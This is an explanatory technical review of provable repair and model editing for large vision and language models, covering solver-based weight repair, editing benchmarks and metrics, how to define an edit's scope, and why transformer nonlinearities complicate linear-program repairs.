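# Provable repair and model editing for large vision and language models

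## What provable repair and model editing each promise

Provable repair and model editing both correct a trained neural network without retraining it from scratch, usually by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Provable repair changes the weights so that the output is guaranteed to meet a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Model editing makes a targeted change to a language model's facts or behaviour, then tests how well the change worked.

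*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives an example of provable repair. SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, labels a photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. The network correctly classifies 93.6% of the standard ImageNet photographs, but only 18% of a collection of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers. Someone repairing it would list misclassified photographs with their correct labels, turn each label into inequalities on the network's outputs, and use a solver to look for a small weight change that satisfies all the inequalities.

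Suppose a language model gives the wrong answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" The correct answer is Horacio Coppola. The question comes from QAEdit, a test collection that Yang, Sun and colleagues built from ordinary question-answering data for *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025). An editor would change the model until it answers this prompt with Coppola, then test it on two more questions. The model should also answer "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" with Coppola, and its answer to a question about the date of a London clock tower should stay the same.

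Provable repair and model editing are both alternatives to fine-tuning, which runs ordinary training steps on the failing examples alone. Fine-tuning is easy, but it can erase much of what the network had already learned.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models and many image classifiers are transformers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and flattens each patch into a vector.

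From there, the two work in much the same way. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much every position matters to it, then adds up their vectors in those proportions. In a text generator, a position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. The feed-forward layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A residual connection adds each layer's output to its input, so a block adjusts the vector rather than replacing it. Normalization rescales the vectors to a standard range, which keeps the numbers from growing very large or shrinking toward zero over dozens of blocks.

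The layers before the output layer produce one final feature vector, **h**. In a vision transformer, **h** is usually the vector for the class token, an extra token processed alongside the image patches to summarize the image. In a text generator, it is the vector at the last position. The output layer is a matrix **W** with one row for each class or each token in the vocabulary, and it computes the scores **Wh**, called logits. An image classifier runs once and returns the class with the largest logit. Under greedy decoding, as *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a language model picks the token with the largest logit, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. An answer therefore takes several runs, and a wrong token changes the input to every later run.

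### Margins and solvers

The margin is the logit of the wanted class or token minus that of its strongest competitor. The wanted class *y* leads a competitor *c* by (**w**<sub>y</sub> − **w**<sub>c</sub>) · **h**, where **w**<sub>y</sub> and **w**<sub>c</sub> are rows of **W**. If nothing before the output layer changes, **h** is constant and the lead is a linear function of the weights. The requirement that a photograph be classified as a fox squirrel then becomes a list of linear inequalities, one for each competing class.

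A linear program (LP) minimizes a linear objective **c** · **x** over vectors **x** that satisfy linear constraints **Ax** ≤ **b**. A quadratic program (QP) has the same kind of constraints but a quadratic objective, such as the sum of the squared weight changes. Solvers handle both in polynomial time when the objective is convex, as it is throughout this field.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how a repair is computed. The squirrel photograph has feature vector (2, 1). The row for fox squirrel is (1, 0) and the row for sea lion is (1, 1), so the logits are 2 and 3 and the squirrel's margin is −1. The repair changes only the fox-squirrel row, by (*a*, *b*), and must raise the margin to at least 1, so 2*a* + *b* ≥ 2. Minimizing |*a*| + |*b*|, which an LP can do with a few auxiliary variables, gives the change (1, 0). Minimizing *a*² + *b*² gives (0.8, 0.4).

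Suppose the network also correctly classifies a photograph of a real sea lion, with feature vector (1, 2), by a margin of 2. The QP's change would cut that margin to 0.4. To limit this drop, the repairer can add the photograph to the preservation set, the inputs whose current outputs enter the problem as constraints. Requiring its margin to stay at 1 or above adds the constraint *a* + 2*b* ≤ 1, and the QP's solution moves to (1, 0).

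### Two sets of measures

Repair papers evaluate a repaired network N′ against the original N on three sets of inputs. Efficacy is the accuracy of N′ on the repair set, and provable repair requires it to be 100%. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) defines drawdown as the accuracy of N minus that of N′ on inputs that represent what the network had already learned, so lower is better. It defines generalization as the accuracy of N′ minus that of N on inputs similar to the repair set but outside it. In the paper's example, repairing a network on a foggy handwritten 7 should also help it classify a foggy 9.

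Editing papers start from the edit scope, the set of inputs whose outputs should change. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang et al., 2023) defines the three usual metrics, all of which are averages. Reliability is accuracy on the edit prompts. Generalization, which some papers call "generality", is accuracy on neighbouring inputs such as rephrasings. Locality is the share of out-of-scope inputs for which the edit leaves the model's prediction unchanged.

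| Inputs tested | Provable repair | Model editing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed ones | Efficacy | Reliability | Repair requires 100%; editing reports whatever rate it finds |
| Similar ones | Generalization | Generalization | Repair reports a gain in accuracy; editing reports the accuracy after the edit |
| Others | Drawdown | Locality | Drawdown uses correct answers; locality uses the old answers, right or wrong |

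The match is loosest in the last row. *HoReN* (2026), an editing paper, computes locality by comparing the final tokens of the old and new outputs, without checking whether either is correct. If a model replaces one wrong answer with another, its locality falls but its drawdown is zero. Drawdown is also zero if the model loses ten correct answers and gains ten elsewhere, though twenty outputs have changed. The "capability" score in *KLOD* (2026) is closer to drawdown. It averages an edited model's results on five general benchmarks, including school mathematics and translation.

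Locality also depends on which unrelated inputs researchers choose. Ideally it would cover everything outside the edit scope, but *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that this set can be excessively large or even infinite, so researchers fix a range of inputs in advance. Even with a fixed set, the test can reveal severe side effects. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned selected layers of GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, on a benchmark of counterfactual statements, reliability was 99.90% and generalization was 97.53%, but locality was only 1.02%, meaning that nearly every unrelated prediction in the test had changed.

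### Four strengths of claim

The weakest claim is a rate measured on a sample, such as the share of test prompts the edited model answered correctly. Nearly all the numbers in the editing literature are of this kind, as are the drawdown and generalization figures in papers on provable repair.

A statistical bound goes a little further. If the test inputs are independent random draws from some source, the results support a claim about the whole source. For example, 300 draws without a failure justify saying with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The bound does not show that any particular input is safe, and it no longer applies when inputs come from a different source, such as a user searching for failures.

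A point guarantee covers every input on a finite list, with no error rate. A region guarantee covers every input in a set defined by a rule. Sotoudeh and Thakur, for example, consider a classifier of handwritten digits whose accuracy falls from 96.5% to 20% in artificial fog. A straight line of infinitely many intermediate images connects a clear image to its foggy version, and their method can repair the network for the entire line. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) guides repairs against discrimination using interval bounds, which are computed ranges that contain every output the network can produce over a set of inputs. The paper reports generalization of up to 93.16% over the entire input space.

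A point guarantee on ten prompts covers only those ten prompts. For a model that will receive millions of different questions, a careful measurement on ten thousand rephrasings may well be more useful, even though it supports a weaker claim.

### Sound methods and complete methods

A repair method is sound if every repair it returns fixes the listed inputs, and complete if it finds a repair whenever one exists. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, claim both properties for their method, REASSURE, which leaves the old weights unchanged and adds a small patch network that is active almost only around the faulty input. The claim holds for networks built with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. These networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions within which the output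 is a linear function of the input. REASSURE does not apply to vision transformers, which are not piecewise linear.

In a comparison of methods, Fu and Li mark Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm as sound but incomplete, although Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that when it returns nothing, no repair exists. The two statements are compatible because the proof covers only changes to one layer, chosen beforehand. That layer is in a rebuilt version of the network, which uses one copy of the weights to decide which units are active and a second copy to compute the values. When the algorithm finds no repair in that layer, changing another layer, or several at once, might still work.

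Incompleteness is common and not in itself alarming, because a sound but incomplete method may find no repair, but it will not return a network that still fails. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, describes its method, which changes only the output layer, as sound but not complete.

### What running the network already proves

For a finite list of inputs, the guarantee does not require a solver. A network with fixed weights, fixed arithmetic and greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input, so running the repaired network once on every listed input is enough to check the guarantee. If every output matches the required one, the point guarantee holds, regardless of how the new weights were produced.

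Repair researchers already rely on checking the repaired network directly. Nawas and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as provable repair if it continues until the network classifies every image in the repair set correctly. Fine-tuning may never reach that point, but if it stops, the whole set is correct. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies its solver to a linear approximation of a curved function, so the margins it computes only approximate those of the real network. It therefore checks the real network after the procedure converges.

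The same reasoning applies to model edits. *WARP* describes ROME, a widely used method for rewriting single facts in a language model, as a heuristic without formal correctness guarantees. That is accurate for the procedure, which doesn't ensure in advance that the model's final answer will be right. But once someone reruns the edited model on the Grete Stern question and gets "Horacio Coppola", that answer is as certain as the label of any repaired photograph. If 990 of 1,000 edits pass this check, there is a point guarantee for those 990 prompts, and the ten failures are known.

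The rerun has to match the computation that users will get, and the editing literature has often been lax about this. Yang and colleagues found that six editing methods averaged 38.5% success under realistic question answering, against about 96% in earlier reports. One cause of the gap is teacher forcing, which tests the model by giving it the correct earlier tokens of the answer instead of its own. If the model ranks every token of the target first under teacher forcing, greedy decoding from the same prompt must begin with the target. The test doesn't check what the model writes after that, and a score of 90% of tokens correct doesn't guarantee that greedy decoding will produce any of the target answers. A different instruction before the question, random sampling, or a later edit also changes the computation and requires a new rerun.

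The solver can find the smallest change to the layer under repair, by a stated measure, that meets the constraints. This is useful, but less so than it sounds. Fu and Li object that the size of a weight change is a poor proxy for the change in the network's behaviour, and that altering even a single weight can affect outputs everywhere. The solver also handles all the constraints together, both those that repair outputs and those that preserve them, whereas fixing inputs one at a time can undo an earlier fix.

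A solver can also report that the constraints have no solution. In the toy case above, if the sea lion photograph has the feature vector (4, 2), the squirrel's lead over the sea lion on that photograph is always twice its lead on the squirrel photograph, whatever the two rows of weights contain, so no change to those rows can correct both classifications. Gradient descent would keep failing, and the person running it could not tell whether the task was impossible or the learning rate was badly chosen.

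Running a network is not enough to verify its behavior over a region, because a region contains infinitely many inputs. If the network is piecewise linear, a proof can reduce the problem to checking finitely many points. In a small example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, the network has one input, and its output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. The graph is straight except for a bend at 1, so checking the two ends and both sides of the bend is enough to verify the whole interval. This works only because a proof guarantees that the graph is straight between those points. Without the proof, the same checks would verify only the points themselves.

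Text is a borderline case because a set of sentences can be finite but too large to test exhaustively. If each of ten positions in a sentence allows five interchangeable words, there are just under ten million variants, which could be tested one by one. With twenty such positions, there are about 95 trillion. A guarantee for that many sentences needs a sound bound, which is a computed range certain to contain the margin of every variant. The range must also be narrow enough to stay above zero.

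## Deciding which inputs a language model fix must cover

A repair starts with a description of the inputs it has to correct. For an image model, these could be, for example, all versions of a photograph in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1%. That description is exact, and the same label is right for every version because changes that small don't alter what the photograph shows. Text inputs are harder to describe because similarity in wording is a poor guide to whether two questions have the same answer. "Who runs the company?" and "Who ran the company?" look almost the same and can have different answers, while a question and its French translation may share hardly any words and have the same answer. Someone has to decide which sentences mean the same as the failing prompt, and which have answers that follow from the corrected answer.

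### Thirteen prompts for one edit

Anna Berg, chief executive of an invented company called Halden Foods, steps down and Tomas Reyes replaces her. A language model trained before the change still answers "Anna Berg" when asked who the chief executive is, so an edit has to change the answer to "Tomas Reyes".

| Prompt | Type | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the chief executive of Halden Foods? | The edit prompt | Must change |
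| Who runs Halden Foods these days? | Paraphrase | Must change |
| Qui est le PDG de Halden Foods ? | Translation | Must change |
| Which company does Tomas Reyes run? | Reversed question | Must change |
| Where was the chief executive of Halden Foods born? | Two-step inference | Must change, to Reyes's birthplace |
| True or false: Anna Berg runs Halden Foods. | Old answer | Must change, to false |
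| Who ran Halden Foods in 2019? | The past | Must not change |
| Who founded Halden Foods? | Same company, other fact | Must not change |
| Who is the chief executive of Brandt Dairy? | Other company, same relation | Must not change |
| Continue this story, in which Anna Berg still runs Halden Foods. | Fiction | Must not change |
| Where does Anna Berg work now? | Consequence for the old answer | Disputed |
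| Where does Tomas Reyes live? | Likely consequence | Disputed |
| Reyes resigned this morning and Berg is back. Who runs Halden Foods? | Prompt that contradicts the edit | Disputed |

We can settle even the 2019 question only because we know from the story why the edit is needed. If Reyes had been in charge all along and the model simply had it wrong, the 2019 answer would have to change too, even though the edit, "Halden Foods, chief executive, Tomas Reyes", would be the same.

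The prompts are disputed for different reasons. Berg may have retired or joined a rival, and the edit doesn't determine which. Reyes has probably moved to the city where Halden has its head office, but this isn't certain. For the prompt about the resignation, a chatbot's owner might want the chatbot to accept fresh news from a user, or to keep to the edit when a user makes something up.

### Where existing benchmarks draw the line

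*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines an edit's scope as the inputs whose true label the edit affects. It introduces SERAC, an editor that stores edits outside the model and uses a classifier to decide when one applies. In the paper's example, the edit makes Boris Johnson the answer to "Who is the UK PM?" Its scope includes rephrasings, the question "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and a true-or-false question about Theresa May. The paper calls an input hard in-scope if getting from the edit to the answer takes some reasoning, and hard out-of-scope if the input only resembles the edit. For example, if an edit changes the class of the warship USS Lawrence, a question about the class of USS Sumner is hard out-of-scope.

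Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous. In practice they replace it with two sampling functions. One supplies in-scope examples, written by hand or generated automatically by methods such as back-translation, which paraphrases a question by translating it into another language and back. The other supplies out-of-scope inputs, some chosen because their embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning) are close to the edit's. The editor trains only on what these two functions produce, although the definition of scope covers every possible input.

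The two most common benchmarks set a much smaller scope. In zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the scope is the edit question and its paraphrases. Accounts differ on where the paraphrases come from. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) says that people wrote them, while *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says they came from back-translation. CounterFact uses false statements to which a model assigns low probability, such as that the Louvre is in Rome rather than Paris. It tests paraphrases, along with facts about other subjects that should not change. Either benchmark would cover roughly the first two of the six Halden prompts that must change.

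MQuAKE extends the scope to questions that use the edited fact as one step in a chain of two to four steps. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that editing performance falls as steps are added. Whether an edit counts as a success can depend on the choice of scope. When Chen and colleagues applied the editing method ROME to GPT-J, the edited model's generalization score was 97.79 on zsRE but 24.82 on MQuAKE, slightly below the unedited model's 26.43.

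#### RippleEdits

RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, represents facts as triples of subject, relation and object. An edit replaces or adds an object, and its ripple effect is the set of other triples that must then appear, change or disappear. Because that set can be very large, the benchmark tests only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object, using six criteria.

| Criterion | What it tests | Example for Halden Foods |
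|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from a rule about the relation | Reyes's employer is Halden Foods |
| Compositionality I | The edited fact, then a fact about the new object | Birthplace of Halden's chief executive |
| Compositionality II | A fact that leads to the subject, then the edited fact | Chief executive of the company that owns a certain biscuit brand |
| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | "Halden" for "Halden Foods" |
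| Preservation | Existing objects, when a relation allows several | Current directors stay when Halden appoints another |
| Relation specificity | Facts about the subject that don't depend on the edit | Halden's founder |

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of such triples. For each of 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues wrote sentence templates and listed by hand the other relations that depend on it. Changing a person's mother, for instance, affects their siblings, aunts and uncles. The paper's abstract gives 5,000 edits, but its breakdown adds up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Each edit has 19 to 27 test questions on average. In a hand check of 200 questions, all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

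Existing editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. Those averages exclude edits that failed on the edit prompt and questions that the model got wrong before the edit. The second filter kept 29% of the questions about recent facts for GPT-2 and 94% of those about popular subjects for GPT-3, so the set of questions tested varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested 100 of the edits about popular subjects under several conditions, found that between 18 and 99 passed the first filter, and warns against comparing the resulting scores.

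The handwritten rules are also a weak point. One example in the paper gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The paper's illustration of relation specificity keeps Prince's mother the same, but its illustration of the logical rules assumes that siblings share a mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's. A repair set can't require both outcomes, although either could be right (Carminowe might be a half-brother).

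#### A structural rule in place of handwritten ones

*UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) samples chains of connected Wikidata facts instead of using hand-written rules for each relation. A question is in scope if the chain it is built from contains the whole edited triple, and out of scope if the chain contains only part of the triple or none of it. A language model turns the chains into sentences, and automatic checks and human reviewers look for errors. The dataset has 311,000 entries across 25 subject areas, each with an edit, an in-scope test and an out-of-scope test. On Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, seven editing methods scored between 49.83 and 89.52 on the in-scope tests, compared with 51.81 for the unedited model.

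The rule is easy to apply at scale, but it fails on questions about the old answer. "True or false: Anna Berg runs Halden Foods" shares the edit's subject and relation but not its new object, so the rule would place it out of scope and treat "true" as still the correct answer. UniEdit builds questions from facts that Wikidata lists, so it may seldom produce this one, but anyone using the rule to write a repair set would have to add it by hand. The benchmark is also only in English, so it doesn't test the French question.

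### Whether correct behaviour is well defined

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a test question often has no right answer after an edit, though all these benchmarks assume it does. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs on learning something new. On this view the correct outputs are those that express what such an agent would then believe, and philosophers haven't settled what that is. In the classic theory, known as AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, the agent should change its beliefs as little as possible, as *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) summarizes it. But when new information contradicts several old beliefs taken together, more than one small change may restore consistency, and there is no accepted theory for choosing among them.

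Several of the paper's twelve problems apply to Halden Foods. Anna Berg's next job is an instance of "many possible worlds". In the paper's example, an edit makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots but doesn't determine which country they share. The answer about Reyes's home depends on background beliefs, such as how often executives relocate, so two rational agents with different beliefs could reach different answers. The resignation prompt is hard because a question and answer alone give no source or date. It is also unclear whether a language model has one set of beliefs to edit or produces the views of whichever author the context suggests. If the second is right, it isn't clear whose belief the edit changes.

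Hase and colleagues also find bad labels in the existing data. In zsRE, the claim "Los Angeles is known for its food" is labeled false. In CounterFact, "actor" is the only correct profession for Tom Hanks, though a Google search lists 13.

To get labels they could defend, they built a small artificial world. They wrote a training text of 204 million tokens in which some facts make others likely, so that where someone studied affects their probable occupation. They trained an 83-million-weight transformer on it, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same text to serve as the rational agent. The Bayesian model counts sentences. Its probability that a person attended a given school is (1 + mentions of that school) divided by (number of schools + mentions of all schools). An edit enters as extra mentions, 1,000 of them in one version of the test. The probability of an occupation is then a weighted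 sum over schools:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten schools and that the text places a woman at school A 20 times and never at any other. An edit then moves her to school B, and the probability of B becomes 1,001/1,030, or about 0.97. If 60% of B's graduates are politicians and hardly anyone else is, the probability that she is a politician should rise to about 0.58. A yes-or-no scope cannot represent this partial change in her occupation.

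After fine-tuning, the transformer gave the new answer to the edit prompt every time, but its accuracy was 1% on related facts whose most likely answer should have changed. This result comes from one small model and one editing method, and the target labels depend on which Bayesian model the researchers choose. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible. For example, an agent that pooled evidence across similar schools would give different labels.

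#### Replies

Some researchers avoid the difficulty by working where a program can compute the right answer. In *DeFAb* (2026), a model revises an explicit theory made of facts, strict rules and default rules that allow exceptions. A program then recomputes the theory's predictions, including consequences that the model didn't mention. *DeltaLogic* (2026) makes small changes to the premises of logic problems and tests whether a model's conclusion changes when it should. On a sample of only 30 problems, Qwen3-1.7B got 66.7% right before the change and 46.7% after. Such work shows that belief revision can have checkable answers in a closed setting. For facts in a language model's weights, this approach helps only to the extent that someone can write the relevant part of the world as rules. That is easy for "the head of a company works there" but hard for where Reyes lives.

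Pinter and Elhadad, in a 2023 critique that Hase and colleagues discuss, go further and argue that language models shouldn't be treated as editable stores of knowledge. They recommend alternatives such as updating the documents a model retrieves. Hase and colleagues disagree because they think developers need control over what a model states as fact.

To repair a model, its owner has to decide which outputs are acceptable, but doesn't have to know what an ideal agent would believe about Anna Berg's next job. The owner can leave a disputed prompt out of both the repair set and the preservation set. However, a guarantee then shows only that the model follows the owner's decision, which may be a poor one.

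An output condition can also rule out a bad answer without choosing a good one. For "Where does Anna Berg work now?", the owner might accept anything except Halden Foods. This condition requires at least one other token to have a larger logit than "Halden", and a linear program can't express "at least one" directly. Someone has to choose that other token in advance, perhaps the start of "I don't know", which means partly deciding what the model should answer instead.

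### Four ways to write the scope down

Once the owner has made these decisions, they have to take a form that a solver or a test can use.

| Form | For the Halden edit | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| List | 200 written questions with their answers | Point guarantee |
| Generator of variants | "Who [runs / leads / heads] [Halden / Halden Foods] [now / today]?" | Point guarantee if every variant can be run; region guarantee, with a sound bound, if there are too many |
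| Probability distribution | Questions about Halden drawn at random from user logs | Statistical bound on the failure rate |
| Rule | Every input that a classifier scores as relevant to the edit | Region guarantee over the inputs the classifier accepts |

A repair that covers a list of inputs can still fail on inputs the list leaves out. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods meant to make a language model unlearn hazardous biology. Accuracy dropped much further on the original test questions than on newly written questions about the same topics. A point guarantee on the original questions could have been true and still misleading about what the model had unlearned. Lists also take a lot of work, because each new edit needs its own labelled inputs, and a guarantee enforces any labels that are wrong. For example, a repair that included the zsRE claim about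 Los Angeles would guarantee that the model denies the city is known for its food.

A generator produces far more questions for the same effort, but some of them will have a different correct answer. If someone adds "last year" to the time words in the Halden template, the repair will make the model answer "Reyes" to questions whose answer is Berg. Rinberg and colleagues generated 352,961 questions by looking up the Wikipedia articles closest to each of 584 topics. For the herbicide Agent Orange, the closest article was about an album called Agent Orange, and the sixth closest was about blood oranges. Such mismatches do little harm in a test for side effects, but in a repair set they would extend the fix to questions about fruit. If a language model generates the questions by paraphrasing, nobody can realistically run every paraphrase it might write, so the guarantee covers only the sentences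 already collected.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REPAIR*, use distributions. (Despite its name, the method is model editing in the sense used here.) Leaving out a term that discourages large weight changes, the training objective for an edit with prompt *x* and answer *y* is

α · loss(*x*, *y*) + β · average loss(*x*′, *y*) + γ · average change(*u*)

Here *x*′ is a random paraphrase of the prompt, *u* is a random unrelated text, and the last term measures how much the model's output probabilities on *u* have changed. The weights α, β and γ balance the three terms. Because two of the terms are averages, the total can be low even if the model fails completely on a few inputs. The second term also requires the same answer *y* for every *x*′. This works for "Who runs Halden Foods these days?" but not for the birthplace question, whose new answer isn't "Reyes". Any statistical bound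 holds only for phrasings drawn from the same distribution.

Of the four, only a rule determines whether a fix covers inputs that nobody thought of. SERAC uses a classifier to estimate the probability that an input falls within the scope of a stored edit, and applies the edit if the probability is at least 0.5. Any guarantee would hold for the inputs the classifier accepts, whether or not those are the inputs people meant the edit to cover, so a paraphrase that scores 0.49 would still get the old answer. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that SERAC uses only the top-ranked edit, so it can't combine several. If one edit names Reyes as Halden's chief executive and another records that he has moved to Lisbon, the question "In which city does Halden's chief executive live?" needs both. A rule can also be geometric, such as every point within a fixed distance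 of a sentence's embedding, though many of those points don't correspond to any sentence.

The repairer also needs to write down the preservation set, and similarity of meaning is an unreliable way to choose what belongs in it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that side effects come mainly from correlations in a model's internal vectors, which needn't match the way people group facts. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses these vectors to predict which facts an edit will disturb. Its predictions correlated with the observed damage 62.2% better on average than those of an earlier gradient-based method. The paper also provides maps of these connections among 11,427 facts for several models. A repairer could use such a map to fill the preservation set with the facts at greatest risk, even if they are unrelated to Halden Foods.

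## Choosing which weights to change: what softmax, layer normalization and GELU do to a linear program

After writing down the repair set, the repairer chooses which weights the solver may change. The squirrel repair could use an LP because the logits were linear functions of the edited weights. Changing two layers at once usually breaks this linearity, because a signal that passes through both multiplies their weights together. Changing even one layer can break it if the layers above are nonlinear, as most of a transformer's are. The main repair methods work around this problem in ReLU networks, but softmax, layer normalization and GELU each invalidate a step of their solution.

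### How a ReLU network becomes a linear program

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the problem using a network with one input *x* and three ReLU units. For *x* between 0 and 1, only the second unit is active, and the output is −*x*. Above 1, the third unit, which computes *x* − 1, is also active, and the output stays at −1. Raising the third unit's weight from 1 to 2 makes the flat piece slope upward, but it also moves the bend from 1 to 0.5, because 2*x* − 1 becomes positive at a smaller *x*. At a fixed input of 0.8, the output stays at −0.8 until the weight reaches 1.25, then rises, so it isn't a linear function of the weight. In a large network, thousands of units may switch on or off like this, and repairing even one layer is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case.

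PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, uses two copies of the network's weights. The first copy determines which units are on and stays fixed, while the repair changes only the second. Because the edited weights don't affect which units are on, the output for any given input is exactly linear in the weights of one layer.

The example network gives −0.5 at input 0.5 and −1 at input 1.5. Suppose the outputs must lie between −1 and −0.8 at the first input and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let Δ<sub>2</sub> and Δ<sub>3</sub> be the changes to the weights of the second and third units, and Δ<sub>4</sub> the change to the third unit's bias (a constant added to its input). The new outputs are

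N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ<sub>2</sub>

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ<sub>2</sub> + 1.5Δ<sub>3</sub> + Δ<sub>4</sub>

The solution with the smallest sum of absolute changes is Δ<sub>2</sub> = 0.6, Δ<sub>3</sub> ≈ 1.13 and Δ<sub>4</sub> = 0, which gives −0.8 and −0.2. The guarantee holds only for the two-copy network. Putting the new weights into a single ordinary network would also move the switches, so the outputs could be different.

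Tao and colleagues avoid the second copy. Their method, APRNN, keeps the original architecture and adds constraints that stop the switches from moving. In their example, a network with three hidden units gives 0.25 at input −1.5, where the output should be between −0.1 and 0.1. Only the first unit is active there. With *w*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> for the weight and bias of each hidden unit, *c* for the output's bias, and 0.5 for the fixed weight from the first unit to the output, the LP contains

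−1.5*w*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0, −1.5*w*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> < 0, −1.5*w*<sub>3</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub> < 0

−0.1 ≤ 0.5(−1.5*w*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>) + *c* ≤ 0.1

The first line keeps the first unit on and the other two off. While it holds, the expression in the second line is the network's exact output. A second input, −0.5, has the same output requirement and adds similar constraints. The solver changes *w*<sub>1</sub> from −1 to −0.4 and *c* from −0.5 to −0.2, which makes the outputs 0.1 and −0.1. The output bias can change along with the hidden layer's weights because it is added to the signal, not multiplied by those weights. For the same reason, APRNN can change the weights of one layer together with the biases of that layer and all later ones.

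Keeping the switches fixed can rule out repairs that exist. Tao and colleagues give an example with inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5, whose outputs must be at most 0.4, at least 0.5 and at most 0.5, respectively. If the network is linear across all three, the middle output is the average of the other two and can't exceed 0.45, so PRDNN finds no repair. APRNN finds one if the user tells it to place a bend between the inputs.

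### From the corners of a region to every point in it

Both methods can also repair a whole region of inputs if the region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Every point in the polytope is a weighted average of its corners, or vertices. If the network is linear over the region, apart from an added constant, its output at that point is the same weighted average of its outputs at the corners. An inequality such as "the squirrel's logit is at least the sea lion's" therefore holds throughout the region if it holds at every corner.

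The argument fails if the network is not linear throughout the region. In another of Tao and colleagues' examples, the output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the two endpoints gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4, but the output at 2 is 0.532 because a unit switches on at that input.

APRNN therefore first removes the bends by requiring each unit in a layer to have an input of the same sign at every corner of the region. A weighted average of positive numbers is positive, so a unit that is on at every corner is on throughout the region, and the same reasoning applies to units that are off. The layer is then linear over the region, so the region's image is another polytope, and the same steps can be repeated for the next layer. In the example, a first LP moves the bend to 3, the end of the interval, and a second sets the outputs at the two ends to 0.1 and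 0.4.

PRDNN keeps the bends fixed and treats each piece between them as a separate polytope. In practice it does this only for one- or two-dimensional regions, because finding the pieces takes too much computation in higher dimensions.

The corner method can cover the whole input space when there are few input dimensions. Tao and colleagues repaired an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs so that it met five safety properties over its entire valid input space. They divided the space into 27,600 pieces, and the repair took 102 seconds. But a box in *d* dimensions has 2<sup>*d*</sup> corners. Letting 16 pixels of a digit image vary gives 65,536 corners, and that repair took 13,193 seconds; letting all 784 pixels vary would give 2<sup>784</sup> corners. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that APRNN's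 LP for a 16-dimensional region has over a billion coefficients and needs 200 GB of memory. They also argue that fixing every switch across a region leaves the solver few repairs to choose from, especially when it has several regions to fix.

### What GELU, normalization and attention do to the constraints

Many transformers use GELU instead of ReLU in their feed-forward layers. GELU(*x*) is *x* multiplied by the probability that a standard normal random variable is less than *x*. Its graph looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, but no part of it is straight, so constraints can't keep a unit on a linear piece. An LP can use a tangent to approximate GELU, but the approximation is accurate only for small changes. For example, the tangent at 0 is 0.5*x*, which gives 0.05 at input 0.1, where the true value is 0.054, and 0.5 at input 1, where the true value is 0.84.

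Tao and colleagues handle some curved functions, as long as parts of them are straight. Hardswish is zero below −3, equal to *x* above 3, and curved in between. Their LP forces every unit onto one of the straight parts, even if its input was close to zero before. This can greatly reduce accuracy. In a small digit classifier that uses Hardswish, repairing one foggy image lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by 0.32 percentage points, and repairing 100 lowered it by 25.28 points. A ReLU network of the same size lost 1.28 points in a similar test with 100 images. With GELU the loss was 42.21 points. The paper sets out constraints for ReLU and Hardswish but not for GELU, which only approaches a straight line at its ends (at input 3 it is about 2.996). Constraints that treated the ends as exactly straight would introduce a small error that a proof would have to account for.

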